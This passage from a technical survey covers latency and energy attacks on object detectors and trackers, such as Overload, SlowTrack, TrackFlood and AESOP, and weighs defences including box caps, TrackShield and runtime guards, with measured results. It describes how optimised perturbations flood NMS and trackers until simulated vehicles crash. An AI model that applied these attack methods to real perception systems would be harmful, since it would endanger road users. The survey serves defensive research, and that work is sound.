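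The default limit of 300 was much less effective. Under attack, phantom boxes filled at least half of the 300 places and sometimes all of them. EVADE nevertheless described 300 as more realistic than the limit of 30,000 used in the original evaluations of these attacks, which barely restricted the output.

### When a limit removes real objects

A cap doesn't judge whether an image is malicious, so an attacker can't fool it as they might fool an attack detector. Gu and colleagues observe that the drawback is its effect on legitimate images that exceed the cap, which the operator controls by choosing the limit. *Can’t Slow Me Down* regards that choice as the main weakness of hard limits. A high limit still lets phantom boxes through, and a low one can reject real objects, particularly in crowd counting and traffic monitoring.

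The size of the problem depends on how many candidates each real object produces. In the clean images that Chen and colleagues tabulated, YOLOv5s sent 234 boxes to NMS in one case and 212 in another, and reported 21 both times, which is roughly ten or eleven candidates per object. At ten each, a crowd of 300 people would produce about 3,000 candidates. With a top-1,000 cap, duplicate boxes for the 100 most clearly visible people could fill every place, and the detector would miss the other 200. The real loss would usually be smaller, because a person needs only one box in the top 1,000 to have a chance of being detected.

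The greedy algorithm also limits the accuracy lost to the admission cap. Whether a box survives depends only on boxes with higher scores, so removing the lowest-scoring boxes cannot change the result for the rest. Of the top 1,000 boxes, NMS keeps the same ones, in the same order, whether it runs on those alone or on all 20,000. If at least 300 of them survive and `max_det` is 300, the final output is the same with or without the cap.

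A cap of 1,000 may be too low to get this benefit under attack. On the median image under Overload, 24,000 boxes entered NMS on YOLOv5s and 2,250 survived, a little under one in ten. If the highest-scoring boxes survived at that rate, the cap would have to be about 3,200 to fill the 300 places in the output.

The more serious loss occurs when phantom boxes score higher than real ones. To hide a car from a top-1,000 list, an attacker needs 1,000 phantoms that each score above the car's best box. Overload produces more than 20 times that many in total. If enough of them outscore the car, the detector finishes the frame on time but misses the car, so the attack causes a detection error instead of a delay.

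Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern. With a small perturbation, Overload sent about 20,000 boxes to NMS. The detector still found 44% of the objects it had found before, but its mean average precision was below 0.001. This score is calculated from detections ranked by confidence, so it would have been far higher if the detector had ranked those objects above the phantom boxes. Many phantom boxes must therefore have outranked real ones. A cap on the same images would probably have discarded many of the objects that the detector still found.

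With the defaults in the Ultralytics code, real objects can already disappear this way, because 300 surviving phantom boxes with higher scores will push an object out of the final list. Raising `max_det` would restore the object, which raising `max_nms` would not, but it would also send more phantom boxes to the tracker.

An operator can choose k between two bounds. The upper bound is the number of boxes the hardware can process before the deadline, which was 4,000 on the example machine. The lower bound is the number of candidates in the most crowded scene the system must handle. If the upper bound is larger, k should be close to it. A high limit has no drawback on an ordinary driving frame with about 100 candidates, and it forces an attacker to create more high-scoring phantom boxes before real objects drop out. NMS can still process the phantom boxes that the limit admits before the deadline.

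If the lower bound is above the upper one, no value of k can both meet the deadline and preserve every object. The operator then has to change something else, such as the processor or the image resolution. Chen and colleagues warn that the right value depends on the model and the dataset, so an operator should repeat the measurement after changing either. The software can record each frame in which the cap removes boxes, with almost no overhead. Such a frame contains either an unusual crowd or an attack, and either way the list of objects may be incomplete.

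### Raising the confidence threshold

A higher confidence threshold also reduces the number of boxes entering NMS. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes every phantom that scores between those values. This could stop an attack whose phantoms only just pass the usual threshold.

A higher confidence threshold, however, does not limit how many boxes can pass it, so in the worst case every box the model can propose could still get through. An attacker who knows the new threshold can optimise for it. Overload's objective rewards higher confidence regardless of the threshold, so some of its phantom boxes may pass a higher one without any change to the attack.

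A higher threshold also reduces accuracy on every frame. Distant, small or partly hidden objects tend to receive lower scores, so the detector loses them even on an empty road, where NMS has few boxes to process. A top-k limit acts like a threshold that rises only when more than k boxes pass. If 20,000 boxes pass a threshold of 0.25 and the 1,000th highest scores 0.7, a cap of 1,000 has the effect of a 0.7 threshold for that frame. On a frame with 100 candidates, the threshold remains 0.25.

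An operator can reasonably raise the confidence threshold if tests on clean images show that the application doesn't need low-confidence detections. But a higher threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on running time unless the operator also caps the number of candidate boxes.

### Separate limits for each part of the image

With a single limit for the whole image, phantom boxes in the sky can displace boxes for vehicles on the road. A per-region limit divides the image into a grid and caps the number of boxes kept from each cell. If an 8 × 8 grid keeps up to 50 boxes per cell, at most 3,200 enter NMS, and phantom boxes in one cell cannot displace boxes in another.

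A regional limit should help most against attacks that keep phantoms away from real objects. Under Groundswell, for example, a global top-k could drop the vehicles in the untouched middle of the image if the phantoms scored higher, but a regional limit reserves places for boxes in that area. Overload is harder to contain because it tends to spread phantoms over the whole frame, and they can compete with real objects in every cell.

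Real objects are also less evenly distributed than the places in the grid. If each pedestrian produces ten candidates, a cell with 50 places can hold all the candidates for only five people. A group at a crossing can exceed that while most other cells are empty. Applying the regional limit after NMS keeps duplicates from taking up places, but then the limit protects only the stage after NMS.

The available test, in *TrackFlood*, combines a global limit with a regional one on the detections that detectors without NMS send to a tracker. The regional limit blocks scattered phantoms that the global limit alone would admit. Gu and colleagues report that the settings that nearly removed the delay kept only 42% to 67% of the detections on clean images. A regional limit in front of NMS would act on different boxes and might discard more or fewer detections, but these results show that dividing the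 image does not remove the trade-off between reducing delay and keeping detections.

### Making every frame cost the same

A stricter approach is constant-time NMS, which takes equally long for every image. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, discuss it as a remedy for a different problem, information leakage. They found that the running time of NMS reveals information about the detector's confidence, because a more confident detector usually sends more boxes to NMS.

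For images with one object, YOLOv3 showed a rank correlation of 0.83 between the number of boxes and the NMS time, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Copying the object into a 7 × 7 grid raised the correlation to 0.9. An outside user could estimate the NMS time by subtracting the expected time for the network from the server's response time.

An attacker can use response time in place of the confidence scores that a service keeps private. Biton and colleagues' attack makes small random changes to an object, favours those that shorten the response time, and repeats until the detector no longer finds the object. On 280 COCO images, it needed smaller changes than a version that used only whether the detector had found the object.

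Constant-time NMS would block this method and keep latency attacks from adding delay in NMS, but only by making every frame as slow as the slowest possible one. If every YOLOv5s frame took the 41.4 ms that Xia and colleagues measured under their strongest attack, throughput would fall from about 66 frames per second to 24, even when there is no attack.

Biton and colleagues judge constant-time greedy NMS impractical for real-time systems, because its worst case can last minutes or even hours on common equipment. In one experiment, they tiled each image in a 5 × 5 grid and sorted the results by whether NMS took more than 75 seconds. In the GPU tests described earlier, the whole frame took only tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Their objection still holds on that smaller scale, since the 41.4 ms frame above misses a 30 ms deadline. Random delays don't save time either, because they have to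 be about as long as the differences they are meant to hide.

An admission cap would make constant-time NMS much faster. The software could admit at most 1,000 boxes and add dummy boxes to any frame with fewer. On the example machine, NMS would then take about 2 ms on every frame, compared with about 660 ms if it had to allow for every box that YOLOv5 can propose. This comparison is an estimate from the timing model, not a test result. Gu and colleagues caution that a fixed number of operations does not guarantee a fixed time, because memory access and other programs on the same machine still cause variation.

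The cap alone sets the worst-case time, so the dummy boxes are worth adding only where an outsider can learn something by timing the detector. A car's detector that only has to meet its deadline can use the cap without them and finish sooner on ordinary frames.

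## Detectors without box suppression, and limits inside the tracker

A cap on candidate boxes limits how long NMS can take, but some newer detectors do not use NMS at all. They are trained to give each object a single confident box, so there are no duplicates to remove and no quadratic step for phantom boxes to slow down. An attack can still make these detectors report phantom objects, which the tracker then has to process.

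### How a detector can work without NMS

DETR (Detection Transformer) makes a fixed number of predictions for every image, for example 100. RT-DETR, a faster successor, makes 300. Each prediction is a box with a set of class scores, and most predictions should score too low to count as objects.

During training, the software pairs each labelled object with a different prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. If two predictions cover the same car, the software pairs the car with the better one, and training penalises the other for reporting an object. Over many images, the network learns to give only one prediction per object a high score.

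This pairing is slow for large sets, but it needs labelled objects, so it runs only during training and doesn't slow the finished detector. On a new image, the detector computes 300 predictions and makes one pass over their scores to drop those below the confidence threshold.

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have two heads, the parts of the network that output boxes. One head learns from several boxes per object, which gives the network more to learn from, while the other, the one-to-one head, learns from a single box per object (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). Only the one-to-one head runs after training. It scores 8,400 locations in every 640 × 640 pixel image, whatever the image shows.

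YOLO26 keeps the other head as an option for users who put accuracy first. That head produces duplicates, so it would normally need NMS, which brings back the exposure to phantom boxes. An operator who chooses YOLO26 as a defence should check which head the exported model uses.

### Timing tests with and without an attacker

The supplement to *Can’t Slow Me Down* tests whether the number of objects affects the running time of DETR and RT-DETR. The researchers copied images of a single apple, dog or person into N × N grids of up to 100 objects. They ran each image 100 times on an RTX 4070 Ti Super and a Jetson Orin NX, and the average time barely changed with the number of objects. Biton and colleagues had used similar grids on YOLOv3 and found that more copies increased the time spent in NMS.

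The test used a grid of apples and shows that a crowded scene does not slow the detectors down, but it did not include any input optimised to slow them. Their design is a better reason to expect constant processing time, since the image size and the number of predictions are both fixed. The supplement's conclusion is tentative and applies only if the number of boxes stays within what the hardware can handle.

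*TrackFlood* ran the missing test by attacking YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR with optimised perturbations of four strengths and timing the detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded board. Their running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal in every case.

### Speed on edge devices

*Can't Slow Me Down* nevertheless rejected detectors without NMS as a defence, because switching to them means changing existing software on the device. It also judged them "far from achieving real-time performance on edge devices". Its own grid test is consistent with that judgement, as RT-DETR took about 150 ms per image on the Orin NX.

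More recent measurements contradict the claim about speed, at least for small models. On the AGX Orin, *TrackFlood* ran the smallest YOLOv10 with ByteTrack, a common tracker, within about 6 ms on 99% of nearly clean frames. With the large RT-DETR model, the figure was 19 ms. *TrackFlood* used a faster board than the grid test and converted the detectors to TensorRT at 16-bit precision. Its times exclude image preparation.

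Detection takes longer on cheaper boards, which leaves less spare time. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) compared YOLO and RT-DETR models on three Jetson boards. Most models took 10 to 20 ms on the AGX Orin but 25 to 80 ms on the smaller Orin Nano. YOLOv10 and RT-DETR ran faster than the YOLO models that use NMS, even when YOLOv10 and RT-DETR needed as much arithmetic or more.

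*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 31.2 ms for the smallest YOLOv10 on the Orin Nano, just within the 33.3 ms available at 30 frames per second. In a benchmark on the same board, the smallest YOLOv5 took about 24 ms. The benchmark timed passes through the network, so it may not have counted the time YOLOv5 needs for NMS.

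Accuracy is no longer a reason to avoid these detectors either. Jocher and colleagues report a mean average precision of 40.9% to 57.5% for the five sizes of YOLO26 on COCO, at 1.7 to 11.8 ms per image. *RF-DETR* (2025), which presents another detector in the DETR family, reports 48.0% at 2.3 ms for its smallest model and 52.9% at 3.5 ms for the next size. Both papers give times for an Nvidia T4, a data-centre card, so these times are a poor guide to speed on embedded boards. On an ordinary processor, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) lists 38.9 ms for the smallest YOLO26 and 80.4 ms for the smallest YOLOv8.

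The objection about existing software still applies, because an operator has to retrain, convert and test a new detector but can lower the cap on candidate boxes by changing one setting.

### How false tracks build up

Trackers solve a pairing problem much like the one in DETR's training, but they must solve it on every frame. The number of comparisons is the number of tracks times the number of detections. Trackers usually predict each known object's position with a Kalman filter, which estimates the object's motion from its past positions.

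The number of comparisons a tracker makes depends on the number of detections and the number of existing tracks, and a cap on detections limits only the first. When a car passes behind a lorry, the tracker keeps the car's track for a while so that it can recognise the car when it reappears. An attacker can exploit this by placing phantom boxes somewhere new in each frame. The boxes match no existing track, so the tracker starts new tracks for them while still keeping the old ones.

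If the detector passes on at most L boxes per frame and the tracker keeps an unseen track for F frames, the number of tracks can grow to about F × L and the comparisons per frame to about F × L². With L = 500 and F = 30, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons. A street scene with 20 tracks and 20 detections needs 400 comparisons. Halving F would halve the worst case, but the tracker would also drop hidden objects twice as quickly.

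*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an attack. Trackers usually delete a new track unless the object reappears for a few frames, so the attack divides the image into regions and shows phantom boxes in one region until the tracker accepts them. It then moves on to the next region, and returns to each one before its tracks expire. If the tracker requires two detections and keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, the attack can maintain tracks in 29 regions.

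The attack optimises the pixels to raise confidence scores, shrink boxes so that they survive NMS, and make returning phantoms match their old tracks. Without the objective that raises confidence scores, the attack had no effect on tracking time.

Ma and colleagues tested four trackers on desktop and workstation GPUs. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a system with YOLOv5 and SORT, a simple tracker, took 1,082 ms per frame under SlowTrack and 411 ms under Overload. Under SlowTrack, every combination of tracker and GPU took at least 555 ms on this dataset. That is longer than even the 500 ms deadline in the sceptical EVADE study, which tested only attacks on NMS.

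Raising the confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 gave little protection. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the increase in tracks fell from about 92 times the normal number to about 68 times.

SlowTrack also tested the measured delays in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simulated car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, in about 30% with delays from attacks on the detector alone, and in none without an attack. Each tracker had ten runs in each of two traffic scenarios. The simulator received only the delay, not the attacked images, so the results show what such a delay could do to this software but don't show that the attack works on a road.

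*SlowPerception* (2024) applied the idea physically by projecting the pattern into driving scenes. It reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory.

### Moving the attack behind the detector

SlowTrack mainly attacked detectors that use NMS. *TrackFlood* examines whether removing NMS protects the whole system. Its attack raises the scores of as many predictions as possible and spreads the boxes over the image so they start separate tracks. *TrackFlood* uses white-box access to make one universal perturbation per detector, then tests each perturbation on 593 new driving frames.

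The table gives the combined detector and tracker time, relative to clean frames, and the share of frames that took longer than 33 ms. A strength of 8/255 means no colour value changes by more than 8 of its 255 levels. OC-SORT is a tracker that spends more time on matching than ByteTrack.

| Detector | ByteTrack, 8/255 | ByteTrack, 32/255 | OC-SORT, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
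| YOLOv10, smallest | 1.47× (0% late) | 6.90× (62%) | 2.11× (0%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| YOLO26, smallest | 1.18× (0%) | 3.10× (0%) | 1.37× (0%) | 5.09× (72%) |
| RT-DETR, large | 1.09× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) | 1.11× (0%) | 2.19× (78%) |

At 8/255, these systems slowed down but met every deadline. At 32/255, which *TrackFlood* treats as a stress test, most combinations missed deadlines. With ByteTrack at 32/255, YOLO26 took 3.10 times as long but missed no deadlines. RT-DETR took only 1.90 times as long but missed the deadline on a quarter of frames, because its slower network leaves less spare time before the deadline.

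BoT-SORT, another tracker, can also correct for camera movement, which takes 12 to 21 ms per frame regardless of the detector's output. In a paired test, the attack made the tracker take 3.08 times as long without this correction and 1.23 times as long with it. The second ratio is smaller only because the correction adds a large fixed time to each frame. With YOLOv10, the correction made some frames late even under the weakest attack.

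The results at 8/255 also depend on the particular perturbation. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack, slowdowns ranged from 1.05 to 1.22 times across runs. Many phantoms belonged to classes such as chairs and umbrellas, so a driving system that drops irrelevant classes before tracking would remove some of them. *TrackFlood* did not test an attack limited to classes such as cars and pedestrians.

All these times apply when the tracker starts after the detector finishes and runs alone. If the two run in parallel on successive frames, the tracker doesn't reduce throughput unless it is slower than the detector.

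### TrackShield's limits at each association stage

A defence against this build-up has to control what the tracker stores and compares. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds such controls to ByteTrack without retraining or access to the detector's weights.

ByteTrack matches tracks and detections in three stages. It first matches tracks to high-confidence detections. It then tries to match the remaining active tracks to weaker detections, because a partly hidden object often gets a low score. Last, it checks new, unconfirmed tracks. TrackShield limits all three stages, because an attacker could fill any stage without a limit.

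Each stage has one limit for tracks and another for detections. TrackShield sets them from clean video, at the 99th percentile of the numbers that normally enter the stage. For one street video, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 detections in the high-confidence stage, 4 and 19 in the low-confidence stage, and 2 and 4 for unconfirmed tracks:

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons

TrackShield limits the matching step to 564 comparisons per frame, however many phantom boxes arrive. If a stage has too many candidates, TrackShield keeps the detections with the highest confidence and the tracks with the longest record of matches. It discards the other detections for that frame, so they can't start new tracks. It leaves the other tracks out of the comparison but keeps them in memory.

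The guarantee covers only the matching. The software still has to sort the candidates and predict a position for every stored track, and both steps take longer as the number of candidates and tracks grows.

### The anomaly score, birth limits and pruning

TrackShield therefore also tries to keep the number of stored tracks down, but only when the scene looks abnormal. It monitors six quantities:

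- the number of stored tracks
- the change in that number since the last frame
- the number of detections waiting to start a new track
- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections
- the share of tracks that found a match
- the share of detections that found a match

For each quantity, it keeps a running average μ and a measure of normal variation s, and scores the current value x as

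z = (x − μ) / s

The anomaly score is a weighted sum of these values. Only increases in the four counts and decreases in the two shares add to it. Decreases in the shares count because phantom boxes match existing tracks less often than real objects do. For example, if a scene normally has 20 tracks with a variation of 2 and now has 28, the tracks add 4 to the score. If new-track requests have also risen from 2 to 5 with a variation of 1, they add 3. Without the other quantities, the score is 7, above the default threshold of 6.

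The alarm uses counts instead of times, so a hot processor or another program on the device can't set it off. Frames that exceed the threshold or reach one of the matching limits don't update the running averages, so an attack is less likely to be treated as normal.

When a frame exceeds the threshold, TrackShield lets at most 15 new tracks start. When three of the last five frames exceed it, TrackShield also deletes suspicious tracks. A track is suspicious if at least two of these are true: it is less than three frames old, it has fewer than two matches, or its confidence is below 0.3.

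Every new track meets the first two conditions, whether or not the object is real, so the tracker can't acquire any new object while pruning is active. In one test under attack, pruning ran on 341 of 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that started on those frames.

### How much time TrackShield saved

Gu and colleagues tested these controls on a Jetson AGX Orin with a YOLOX detector limited to 500 detections per frame. They used the part of SlowTrack's code that raises confidence scores and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The last column gives the time within which 99% of frames finished.

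| Condition | Average stored tracks | Average tracking time | Whole frame, 99% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Clean, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms |
| Attack, birth limit and pruning only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms |
| Attack, matching limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms |

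The matching limits account for most of the saving. They cut the tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 ms without recognising the attack. Adding the other controls reduced it to 6.27 ms, entirely through pruning. The birth limit of 15 never applied, because the matching limits left at most four detections per frame that could start a track.

The remaining difference still affected how many frames missed their deadline. This system took more than 33 ms even on clean frames, so Gu and colleagues set the deadline at 50 ms. Without a defence, every attacked frame was late. With the matching limits alone, 79.6% were late, and with full TrackShield, 0.7% were.

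The 12.62 ms figure also depends on the length of the test. In this version of ByteTrack, an active track that the limits exclude is never marked as lost, so it never expires. The number of stored tracks grew throughout the 300 measured frames, and a longer attack would probably have increased the tracking time. A tracker that counted excluded tracks as unseen would delete them after 30 frames and avoid this growth, but Gu and colleagues did not measure the tracking time with that change.

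Full TrackShield had a similar effect on the six videos where the attack worked, cutting tracking time by a factor of 22.9 to 26.9. On a seventh, the attack only raised the average number of tracks from 41.5 to 50.2, but TrackShield still reduced it to 4. The defence can therefore remove most real tracks in response to an attack that would have done little harm.

### What TrackShield costs in accuracy

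Gu and colleagues measured accuracy with MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false boxes and identity switches) to labelled objects. The table gives the results on 400 clean frames with 12,075 labelled objects.

| Anomaly threshold | MOTA | Objects missed | Frames with a birth limit or pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.57% | 3,860 | – |
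| 4 | 17.43% | 9,938 | 99.8% |
| 6 (default) | 56.51% | 4,007 | 5.2% |
| 8 or 10 | 56.75% | 3,975 | 0.5% |

At the default threshold, TrackShield lowers MOTA by about one percentage point. At a threshold of 4, it flags nearly every ordinary frame as an attack, keeps deleting new tracks and misses most objects. Exempting tracks from deletion on their first frame and relaxing the rule on matches raised MOTA at that threshold to 56.99%, but the same change let more than 6,000 false boxes through under attack.

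The one-point loss in accuracy and the tracking time of 6.27 ms come from different settings. For the accuracy test, Gu and colleagues recalculated the matching limits, which then allowed 1,986 comparisons per frame instead of 564. The tighter limits may reduce accuracy by more than one point. Both sets of limits came from clean frames of the test video, but a deployed camera will sometimes record a busier scene than the one used to set its limits.

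Under attack, a tracker defended by TrackShield finishes on time but detects almost no real objects. The undefended tracker found about 32% of the real objects but also produced 189,508 false boxes. With TrackShield, there were at most 44 false boxes, but the tracker found only 28 of the 12,075 real objects. Gu and colleagues present the system as a way to keep the tracker responsive, not to restore its accuracy. They argue that a prompt but poor result gives other safety systems a chance to react, while a stalled tracker leaves the car acting on old information.

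For that to work, the other systems need a warning that the result is poor, which the matching limits can provide. In the accuracy test at the default threshold, the limits removed candidates on every attacked frame and on 11.2% of clean ones. One such frame means little, but a long run of them is a good reason to stop trusting the list of objects.

### The cost of re-identification

Some trackers also compare what objects look like. In a step called re-identification, they run a small neural network on each detection to turn the image inside the box into a list of numbers. This step happens before matching, so TrackShield's limits come too late to reduce its computation.

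Gu and colleagues tested a partial version of TrackShield on BoT-SORT with re-identification. The attack raised the tracking time from 108.6 ms to 26.65 seconds per frame. TrackShield reduced it to 10.94 seconds, still about 100 times the normal time. Re-identification took about 10.85 of those seconds.

A limit between the detector and the tracker would reduce this load, because the detections it removes never reach re-identification. In the terms used for NMS, an emission cap on the detector is also an admission cap for the tracker. *TrackFlood* tests such a limit, which passes only the K highest-confidence detections to the tracker.

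On RT-DETR at 8/255, K = 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times but kept only 42% of the detections on clean frames. K = 20 kept 70% with a slowdown of 1.06 times, and K = 40 kept 97% with a slowdown of 1.07 times. YOLO26 outputs fewer boxes, so it lost a smaller share of its detections. K = 10 kept 95% and reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times. K = 5 reduced it to 1.03 times but kept 67%.

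The 42% figure may overstate the loss of real objects. On the same clean frames, RT-DETR reported an average of 22.8 objects and YOLO26 only 6.0, so some of the discarded boxes were probably false or unimportant. *TrackFlood* counts detections without checking whether they are correct, so the loss of real objects is unknown.

Even so, K = 10 is a poor trade-off at this strength, because the attack made no frame late with ByteTrack. A looser limit could be more useful against the stronger attack. At 32/255, YOLO26 sent an average of 98 detections to the tracker, and K = 15 would have admitted at most 15. That limit removed almost nothing from clean frames. *TrackFlood* did not time the layer at that strength, and phantoms with higher scores than the real objects could still take all 15 places.

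This layer doesn't stop tracks from building up. With K = 15 and a memory of 30 frames, an attacker could still keep about 450 tracks alive. *TrackFlood* recommends combining this layer, which controls the work done for each detection, with limits inside the tracker, which control the matching. Nobody has published a test of the combination.

The evidence for both defences comes from one research group. Zonghua Gu is the first author of *TrackFlood*, *TrackShield* and the survey that summarises them. None of the tests used an adaptive attack, one optimised with knowledge of the defence. Such an attack couldn't push the matching above its limit, but it could target steps the limit doesn't cover, such as re-identification and predicting each track's position.

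## Time and energy limits enforced while the model runs

A runtime guard stops or skips work once the system reaches a time or energy limit, whichever step caused the delay. It can cover the whole pipeline, while a cap on boxes or tracks protects only one step. The operator doesn't have to predict the attack, but Gu and colleagues point out that the guard turns an overrun into missing or partial results. Its value therefore depends on what the system does when that happens.

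### When the software checks the clock

A guard can act only when the software checks the time. GPU software normally starts a routine such as NMS and lets it finish, so the checks fall before and after it. If the limit is L and the longest step that can start just before it takes u, a frame can run for

L + u

A time limit works best with a cap on the work inside each step. On the example machine from the deadline calculation, NMS takes about 660 ms when it processes every box that YOLOv5 can propose. If NMS starts just before a 30 ms limit expires, the frame could run for about 690 ms. An admission cap of 1,000 boxes cuts NMS to 2 ms, so it can overrun the limit by only that much.

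The Ultralytics NMS code sets a time limit for each batch, a group of images processed together, and abandons the rest of the batch when time runs out. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of timeout takes effect after the software has finished an image, and the next batch has to wait until then. The attacked image therefore gets its results, while the clean images after it in the batch may get none.

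Suppose a server batches one image from each of eight cameras and allows 150 ms for NMS. Under Overload, the median image on a Jetson NX took about 200 ms longer than a clean one. If that image comes first in the batch, the other seven cameras lose their results, but if it comes last, none of them do. With a random position, an average of 3.5 clean images lose their results for each attacked one. A car that processes one frame at a time has no other images to skip, so this limit doesn't protect it.

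A separate limit for each image would avoid the harm to other cameras, provided the software could interrupt the work. Chen and colleagues measured a stream of images on the same board, where YOLOv5s handled 43.5 clean images per second. When a quarter of the images were attacked ones, the average time rose from 23 to 81 ms and the rate fell to 12.3 per second. If a guard could stop each attacked image at 50 ms, the average would be

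0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × 50 ≈ 30 ms

The system would process about 34 images per second and return results for 25 of them, compared with about 9 clean images per second without the guard.

Chen and colleagues list a time limit among the possible defences, but note that the operator has to reset it for each device. They also warn that a strict cap on the number of boxes entering NMS can make the model ignore some objects. A time limit is cruder, because it can discard every object in the image.

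### What to do with a late frame

The system can respond to a late frame in several ways, and the consequences differ between a car and a surveillance camera. The effects described below are estimates based on how each system uses its detections, not test results.

| Response | Cost in a driving system | Cost in a surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the frame | No new detections while the car keeps moving | A gap in live alerts, but the system can store the frame and analyse it later |
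| Return partial results | The planner may treat a missing object as clear road | An incomplete count or list |
| Reuse the last output | Old positions, and no sign of anyone who has just stepped out | Little loss in a quiet scene, but a new arrival goes unreported |
| Switch to a smaller model | More missed distant and small objects | Similar losses, which matter less for counting than for identification |
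| Stop safely | A stopped car, which may itself be a hazard | No monitoring, which may be what the attacker wants |

At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car travels 0.46 m between frames, so one dropped frame matters little. But a universal perturbation can make every frame late, and after 30 dropped frames the car has travelled almost 14 m without a new detection. Reusing the last output doesn't solve this because that output becomes outdated, so the software needs to limit how old a reused output can be. A tracker can help for a few frames by predicting where known objects have moved.

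Partial results are often of limited use. GPU versions of NMS compare every pair of boxes before keeping any, so an interruption during the comparisons leaves nothing to return. The simple greedy version would return its highest-scoring boxes, though many may be phantoms.

Switching to a smaller model saves time and may also make the attack ineffective, because Overload did not transfer between sizes of YOLOv5. This protection may fail if the attacker optimised the perturbation against both models. The smaller model must already be in memory, and switching usually helps only from the next frame, because the late frame has used up its time.

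For a car, a reasonable sequence is to reuse predicted positions for a few frames, then switch models, and slow down or stop if the delays continue. Gu and colleagues caution that attackers can target a safety fallback. In this sequence, an attacker who keeps delaying the detector can make the car slow down or stop.

### A test with several models in a row

Many systems pass each detection to further models, which read number plates or recognise faces. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic-monitoring pipeline of this kind. Its RT-DETR detector sent people to a face-recognition branch and cars to a plate-reading branch. Processing one face took about 10 billion arithmetic operations and one plate about 332 billion, so the attack made the detector report cars.

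They then tried three ordinary production settings. The first processed requests in batches of 16, and the second raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. The third put a 100-item buffer between the models, and the buffer dropped new items when it was full. Each row below covers ten images.

| Setting | Images per second | Plate requests processed | Requests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
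| Clean images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and buffer | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Batching doubled the speed, but the pipeline still had to process every request and remained almost at a standstill. Only the buffer restored a usable rate, and it did so by discarding 9,011 of 9,315 requests (96.7%). The same buffer dropped no requests on clean images.

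The test doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. Ten clean images produced only six plate requests, so nearly all the discarded requests were for phantom cars. The number of real cars missed depends on their place in the queue. Each attacked image also produced about 930 requests, three times the 300 predictions that a standard RT-DETR makes, so the detector or the step after it must have worked differently from the standard version.

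The milder settings helped when attacks were rare. When one image in a hundred was attacked, throughput fell from 0.662 to 0.319 images per second, and batching with the higher threshold raised it to 0.686. When one in ten was attacked, the same settings raised it only from 0.037 to 0.111.

An attacker needs far fewer phantoms here than against NMS, because each one triggers a compute-heavy model. In a separate test, Li and colleagues made perturbations for one YOLOv5 model and ran them on a larger YOLOv5 and on YOLOv8. The detectors passed on between 4 and 65 detections per image, and the pipelines did roughly 4 to 58 times their normal arithmetic. EVADE's finding that NMS attacks don't transfer may therefore be less reassuring for a pipeline like this. The evidence is limited, though, because these pipelines used untrained or partly trained models.

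Li and colleagues propose, but did not test, a budget for each branch based on its share of normal traffic. If clean images produce 0.6 plate requests each, a budget of five per image would leave ample room and allow at most 50 requests for ten images. High-scoring phantoms could still use up the budget, but the software could report that the branch had reached its limit.

### Why a time limit can miss an energy attack

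Time and energy don't always rise together. In a simpler version of the traffic pipeline, Li and colleagues compared attacks on the two branches. Phantom cars increased the arithmetic by a factor of 983 and the running time by a factor of 87. Phantom people increased the arithmetic by a factor of 336 but the running time by a factor of 305, because the software handled many small face-recognition jobs one after another. A time limit would therefore respond more strongly to the phantom people, even though they caused less arithmetic.

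The difference was larger in a smart-home pipeline that ended in a large language model. The attack doubled the response time, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds, while the reported number of operations rose 870-fold. The reported 3.25 billion operations without the attack are too few to include the language model, so the increase for the whole system was much smaller than 870-fold, but an operator with a 15-second time limit would still not have noticed the extra work.

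### Energy limits and sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in a paper published in 2021. An early version of that work, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, included a defence, which was a cut-off on the total energy that one inference may consume. The cut-off is easy to justify where an attack multiplies energy use. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) says the original attack raised the energy use of language models to about 30 times the normal level.

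The effect on ordinary image classifiers is much smaller, because there the attack can only reduce activation sparsity, the share of zeros among the values that pass between layers. Many vision networks get these zeros from a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. If a share d of the values is normally non-zero, then on hardware that skips zeros the attack can raise the work that depends on these values by at most

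1/d

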